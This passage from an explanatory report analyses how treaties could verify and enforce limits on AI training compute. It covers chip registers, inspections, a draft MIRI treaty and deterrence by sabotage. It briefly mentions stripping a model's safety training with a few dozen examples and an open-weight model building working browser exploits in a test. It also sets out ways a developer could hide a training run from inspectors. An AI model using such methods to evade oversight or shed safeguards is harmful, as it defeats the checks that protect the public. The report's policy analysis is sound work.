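| On-chip records | Amount and kind of computing | Chip designers and makers | Falsified counters, older chips | About 5 to 8 years to wide use |
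| Repeating declared work | False accounts of training | Developer, plus a trusted cluster | Manipulated data, inexact results | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Staff, and states that protect them | Loyalty, fear | Ready |

Baker and colleagues believe that each of their six layers could verify compliance alone once it was fully working, and that all six together would leave little room for cheating. If the layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But the layers can fail together, because a government that expels inspectors, as North Korea did, can also disconnect the taps and sensors and forbid interviews. Other countries would then have to rely on satellites, spies and perhaps a whistleblower.

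Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods they studied need years of research. They argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so an agency without trusted chips could station more inspectors in the data centres. This is a good answer if governments are frightened enough to agree to it, which Scher and Thiergart assume from the start.

Koopmanschap and Barten see the main weakness in the handling of hidden data centres, which most of the proposals they compared cover less thoroughly than known ones. They consider known sites controllable even with today's tools, because inspectors who remain unsure about a site can have its power cut. That may be technically true, but few governments would switch off a data centre that serves banks and hospitals because inspectors had doubts about one customer. The paper leaves out political obstacles and how the United States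 and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Chips compared with nuclear material

Nuclear material is easier to detect at close range than AI chips because it emits radiation and leaves particles behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. A working chip gives off only heat, whether it is training a forbidden model or recommending videos, and it leaves no traces in a building once removed.

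Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Plutonium is a powder or a liquid in much of a processing plant, so even honest operators can't measure it exactly. Each chip is a single object with a serial number, so an honest owner should be able to account for every one.

Belfield's count of suppliers showed that few companies make the chips, which also makes them easier to control, at least until China builds its own supply chain.

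Civilian use makes chips much harder to control than highly enriched uranium. The uranium has few civilian uses, mostly in research reactors and medical isotope production, so a secret stock is suspicious in itself. A building with 29,000 H100s is an ordinary business asset, and OpenAI alone was using about 60 times as much compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training and half to serve customers. An operator can switch many of these chips from permitted to forbidden work by changing the software.

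Chips also become obsolete quickly. Half of any stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, whereas chips last several years and fall behind newer ones even sooner. Epoch AI's modelling suggests that Nvidia's GB300 can run about eight times as many AI agents as its H200, although *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed in a test with one model. A hidden stock therefore loses value unless somebody keeps adding to it. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report 20 million AI chips worldwide for 2026 and say there may be about 200 million by the end of 2028. Over that period, a million hidden chips would fall from 5% of the world's stock to 0.5%.

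That would make it hard for a cheat to overtake the leading developers, but the cheat could still reach a fixed level of danger by using the old chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What a chip count misses

More efficient training makes a secret run cheaper and easier to hide. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 7,200 after 16 months. Those chips would draw around 10 megawatts, near the point where the satellite software began to miss sites. The shortest estimate for putting tamper-resistant counters into wide use is five and a half years, and by then the model would need fewer than 100 chips. The trend may well slow before that, but the agency should still choose methods it can use soon over better ones that would take years to deploy.

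A developer can also spread a training run over many sites. Twenty-nine buildings with 1,000 chips each would look like ordinary commercial property from above. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines in several countries, connected over the internet. That run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be over 1,600 times larger, and nobody has publicly shown that the method works at that scale. Scher and Thiergart still conclude that an agency may have to monitor quite small data centres, because a treaty would give cheats a reason to develop the technique. The agency would then have to cover thousands of sites that it could otherwise ignore.

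Older hardware is less of a worry. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, does 16-bit calculations at about a third of the H100's speed. A secret run would need over 90,000 A100s and considerably more electricity, which would make the site easier to find. Gaming processors are harder to deal with because Nvidia has sold many millions of them to private buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and a register could hardly include them all.

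Limits on training also do not cover what people do with finished models. A company could obey the limit and then run a million copies of a model to hack computers. Reinforcement learning may also be mistaken for serving customers, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. To monitor all use of a model, the agency would need to know everywhere it runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring those closely. An agency that measured only raw speed would underestimate the growth in use. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

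That is impossible with open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. No register of data centres would have prevented someone from doing the same with a downloaded copy.

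In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) reports that attackers can remove a model's safety training in minutes with a few dozen examples. But he argues that a ban on open weights would push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services, and would hurt countries that can't train their own models. He proposes instead to let models circulate and build controls into chips to log or limit unapproved jobs. This could work for future data centres but would not affect the computers people already own, so an agency worried about a particular capability would have to test the model before its developer published the weights.

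### Inspectors and secrets

Companies have good reason to worry about inspectors. An inspector could carry a model's weights out on a storage device or see customers' data, which may include medical records or military plans. Governments also object because a precise list of a country's data centres would help anyone planning to bomb or break into them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer called managed access. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, and must then find another way to address the suspicion. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the compromise remains largely untested. It would also be less useful in a data centre, where inspectors need to examine the same computers the host may log off.

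Other solutions are meant to reveal a result without revealing the data behind it. A developer could give the agency a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number. Inspectors could later confirm that they were testing the same model without holding a copy. With "confidential computing", a chip runs only programs that both sides have approved and keeps the data unreadable to both. The inspectors might learn only that a run had stayed below the limit. Some Nvidia chips already have this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government.

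British and Norwegian scientists worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament from 2007. They built a sealed detector that measured a warhead's radiation and showed only a green or red light. Each side had to be sure that the device did not leak secrets and that the other side had not rigged it. Network taps would raise the same two fears. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices thoroughly, and suggest that any mechanism able to switch chips off should need the approval of several parties. Ansari adds that the equipment does not have to be impossible to break into, provided that a break-in leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

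Military data centres are the hardest case, because no major power is likely to open them to inspectors. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement has a similar gap, which lets a state withdraw material from inspection for use in submarine reactors. In an AI treaty, one exempt site of 40 megawatts would be enough for the secret run. Governments could limit the exemption without letting inspectors inside by declaring how many chips their armed forces hold and allowing the agency to count new deliveries at the gate. Other countries would then at least know how large a secret run could be.

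The United States and China could test much of this equipment before they agreed on any limit. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat them. In a simple version, one side would run declared jobs on an old cluster that held no secrets and hide an undeclared job among them. The other side would try to find it.

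## A draft treaty with inspectors and penalties, and the problem of enforcement

Detecting a secret training run does little good unless somebody can then stop it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an authority that could do both. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, with limits, inspections and penalties, and they explain the reasons for each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose leaders believe that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) would kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods. The treaty would prohibit superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

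Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign. They describe a gradual path that starts with joint declarations, then adds secure channels between the United States and China, and later limits training. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would be an early step on that path.

### Two governments in charge

Any state could join, but the treaty's Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. Each could also veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and adjust the rules. The head of that body could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

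The Council could even amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. A member such as Germany or Brazil might have to obey limits it had never accepted, and could only recommend changes or leave. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects where AI development happens, and they expect a small Council to react faster. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could hardly join a treaty that China leads. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

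### What sixteen chips can do

The treaty would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its code and data, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing.

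Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models, but under continuous monitoring. Clusters of 16 H100s or fewer would not be monitored, so the treaty relies on them being too slow to do much harm.

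Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 achieves half its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen chips would together do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table also shows the time required at the slower speed assumed earlier for an H100.

| Compute used (FLOP) | What the treaty says | Time on 16 H100s, authors' speed | Time on 16 H100s, slower speed |
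|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Report and approval required above this | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of old models above this | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training above this | 2 years | 5 years |

Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the treaty's main limit, and most people would be discouraged by having to wait that long. But somebody with a downloaded model and 16 chips in a rented office could break the limit on further training in only 73 days. A group could also reach the main limit in 73 days by putting 16 chips in each of ten buildings, for about $5 million, if the connections between the buildings worked well enough. This would be illegal because the treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the buildings were connected.

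### Banning research and switching off chips

Better algorithms would erode these limits too. By the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could reach in 81 days a capability that takes them two years to reach now. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient general training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Members would have to prevent people from publishing or teaching prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

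Each treaty member would need an agency to punish violators. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, few enough to keep track of, but that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. The ban would therefore probably work much better against companies than against individuals.

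The most unusual rule requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must be able to confirm that the chips stay off. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a plant can keep running while inspectors say that they cannot draw a conclusion. The treaty's stricter rule would give owners a strong reason to help the inspectors. However, the technical body would issue the shutdown orders, so the United States could veto one against an American data centre.

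Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to do much dangerous AI research. That assumption looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026. They had warned that a later treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and that this would require more intrusive inspections.

### One violation, from a tip to a raid

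Suppose a company in an ordinary member state hides 1,000 H100s in a cold-storage warehouse and starts a training run. At the speed the paper assumes, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under 12 days.

On day 4 a technician reports the site through the technical body's anonymous channel. Members must protect her from retaliation and offer her and her family asylum. Another member state asks the host government about the warehouse. The host must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain within five days. On day 9 it replies that the building belongs to a medical imaging firm.

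The accusing state doesn't believe this and asks for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Washington and Beijing agree on day 10, and the host must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member can watch the building and search people and vehicles as they leave. Inspectors approved by both the host and the accuser enter on day 11, with less than a day to spare. They might have arrived on day 6 if the accuser had gone straight to the Council, which the treaty allows. On either timetable, the company could still send a copy of the unfinished model abroad over the internet, which searches outside the building would not prevent.

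The Council would then have to find that a violation took place. It could order closer monitoring, make the host give up chips and call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", meaning cyberattacks on the project, seizure of the chips or military strikes on the site. Any member with credible evidence could take such action without the Council's permission, but should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

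The procedure would look very different if another kind of state hosted the warehouse.

| Host of the hidden site | Right to inspect | Who makes a formal finding | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision | The United States and China together | Loss of chips, sanctions |
| Member that refuses entry | On paper only | The United States and China together | Sanctions, then possible attack |
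| State that never joined | None | Nobody needs to | No chip sales, sanctions, then possible attack |
| United States or China | Only with its own consent | Only with its own consent | Whatever the other power is willing to do |

### Vetoes, withdrawal and delay

The Council could not order an inspection of the United States or China against its will, although most of the world's compute is in those two countries. Either could also use its veto to protect a third country, as permanent members of the Security Council can. Scher and colleagues try to get around this by giving the American and Chinese intelligence services everything the technical body learns. Each government could then reach its own conclusions about sites in the other country, but it would still have to threaten the other government to stop a training run there.

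A member can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and the authors acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention tougher options that they left out of the draft, such as the United States and China installing switches in each other's data centres, or making new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

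Punishing a company would require the cooperation of its home state. In the late 1980s the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. The United States publicly accused the firm, but only West German courts could jail its director. The West German government at first played down the American evidence, but a court sentenced him to five years in prison in 1990. A government might be even slower to act against an AI company that its army and economy rely on.

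Delay helps the violator because training is fast and its result is easy to copy. With 10,000 H100s, a run would pass the treaty's limit in about 28 hours, before an inspector had any right to enter. The IAEA's Board took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach. But a low limit leaves some room for delay. The 1,000 chips in the warehouse would need over three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors who arrived a month late might still prevent the largest runs. This is the best argument for setting the limit well below the level anyone considers dangerous, though better algorithms would weaken the argument.

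### The inspections that nobody has requested

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state requested a challenge inspection under that convention between 1997, when it took effect, and July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW still trains inspectors to conduct one, but 51 member states had not told it where an inspection team could enter their territory.

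States have often had reason to request an inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years but never requested one. In FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain accused Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok on British streets in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Governments have used milder procedures, such as the request for clarification that France joined in March 2026, recorded in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Such a request seeks an explanation from another member and involves no site visit.

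A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. Governments have sometimes preferred force. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. One target was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had found no sign of banned activity the previous November.

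The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, and OPCW teams have investigated in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere under other arrangements. But the draft AI treaty would make a challenge inspection harder to obtain than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41 members of the organisation's Council vote against it within 12 hours, while an inspection under the draft would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

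The draft improves on the chemical convention in one way, by letting the Council propose an inspection based on the technical body's analysis. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation, as its director-general reminded members in OPCW (2025), so a government must be willing to make an accusation. Under the AI treaty, smaller states could avoid accusing a powerful neighbour by name.

### Chips for members only

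A treaty could rely less on punishment if membership brought benefits. As in Belfield's bargain, members could buy AI chips and non-members normally could not. Economists call such an advantage a club benefit, and it gives states a reason to join that doesn't depend on their fear of superintelligence. Members would still need the Council's approval to buy chipmaking machines, because a state could otherwise join, build a chip factory and leave.

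*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds controls that work before anyone breaks a rule, including built-in limits on computation and chip licences that expire. The paper compares these controls to withholding tax from wages, which is easier than collecting it after people have spent the money.

Expiring licences would also change the effect of a veto. When governments must vote for a penalty, a veto protects the violator, but chips that need every licensing state to renew their permission would stop working if one state refused. A state could use that power as blackmail in an unrelated dispute, so the treaty would need strict rules about when a licensor may refuse renewal.

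Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready to use, and chips already in data centres would keep running without them. A chip club would work best against middle-sized countries with no chip industry, but these are also the countries least likely to build a frontier model first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of enforcement without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to lead Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its projects. The rivals might start with spying and hidden interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every major power expects this, none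 should try to race ahead. They call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it largely exists already.

The idea fits the distribution of power well, because neither China nor the United States needs anyone's vote to hack the other's data centres. The threat also works quickly, at least in theory.

But deterrence requires both sides to know what will provoke an attack. A rival watching a data centre might not know whether the centre was training a dangerous model or serving customers, whereas a nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developer has saved copies of its work at other sites. A government that expected an attack would have reason to hide its projects, which would make them harder to spy on.

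The MIRI treaty contains a similar threat but would make it more predictable. Members would agree on the limits in advance, inspectors would supply evidence, and the attacker would have to explain its actions. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American bombing of June 2025. Those attacks destroyed equipment, but after the bombing the IAEA could no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium was. A similar strike on data centres could leave inspectors unable to track the surviving chips.

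### Leaving enforcement to national regulators

Governments could also agree on common rules and let each country enforce them on its own. A national regulator can send police to a building, freeze a company's money and prosecute its managers without asking a foreign rival for permission. Every design for international control depends on these powers too. Under the MIRI treaty, national agencies would punish banned research and locate most of the smaller clusters.

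The ozone treaty is an encouraging example. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer, had been rising for several years. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. No other country imposed sanctions. The Chinese government had little to gain from the illegal production, and foreign scientists could measure the gas from outside the country.

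AI lacks both advantages. Nobody can detect a training run by sampling the air, and a government may believe that the company breaking the rules is helping it win a race. National enforcement could therefore deal with a reckless start-up or a smuggling ring, but it would fail if the government were behind the violation or quietly approved of it. The United States and China would each want a way to check on the other before restraining its own companies.

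### Liberty, power, war and lost benefits

The research ban would restrict speech as well as machines. In the United States, a teacher who explained a prohibited training method might break the law, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether a similar rule for privately developed nuclear secrets is constitutional. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say they would keep them narrow. But they argue that unrestricted research would eventually make home computers dangerous, and that governments would then have to monitor those too. That is why a compute limit alone would fail, but it would be very hard to separate prohibited research from permitted research, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

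Authoritarian governments could also misuse lists of researchers and permanent monitoring of data centres. The paper argues that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence. It suggests limiting the authorities' powers and being more open about how officials use them. The comparison persuades only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely fairly soon and that its owners might be able to control it. Even then, the treaty would give two governments exceptional authority over everyone else's AI. Companies in those two countries could keep using powerful existing models, while other countries could not train models to match them.

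Scher and colleagues respond to concerns about war by arguing that force would be a last resort and that clear rules are safer than unspoken threats. The draft forbids attackers to annex territory or change a regime. But it justifies pre-emptive attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would count a training run as an armed attack. A state that never signed the treaty would not feel bound by its members' promise to treat an attack as harmless. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how wrong a government can be about another country's weapons, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could kill far more people than the suspected model would have.

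The harm from doing without better AI is harder to estimate. A more capable general model might speed up the search for a cancer treatment, and some patients would die waiting during a halt of several decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful capabilities. They would keep current models in service, allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, and end the halt once alignment research (work on making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) had a long record of success. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

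Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower figure. A reader who accepts 10% has good reason to consider drastic measures. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to one in a thousand could reasonably prefer incident reporting and independent tests, which governments could introduce without military strikes on data centres.
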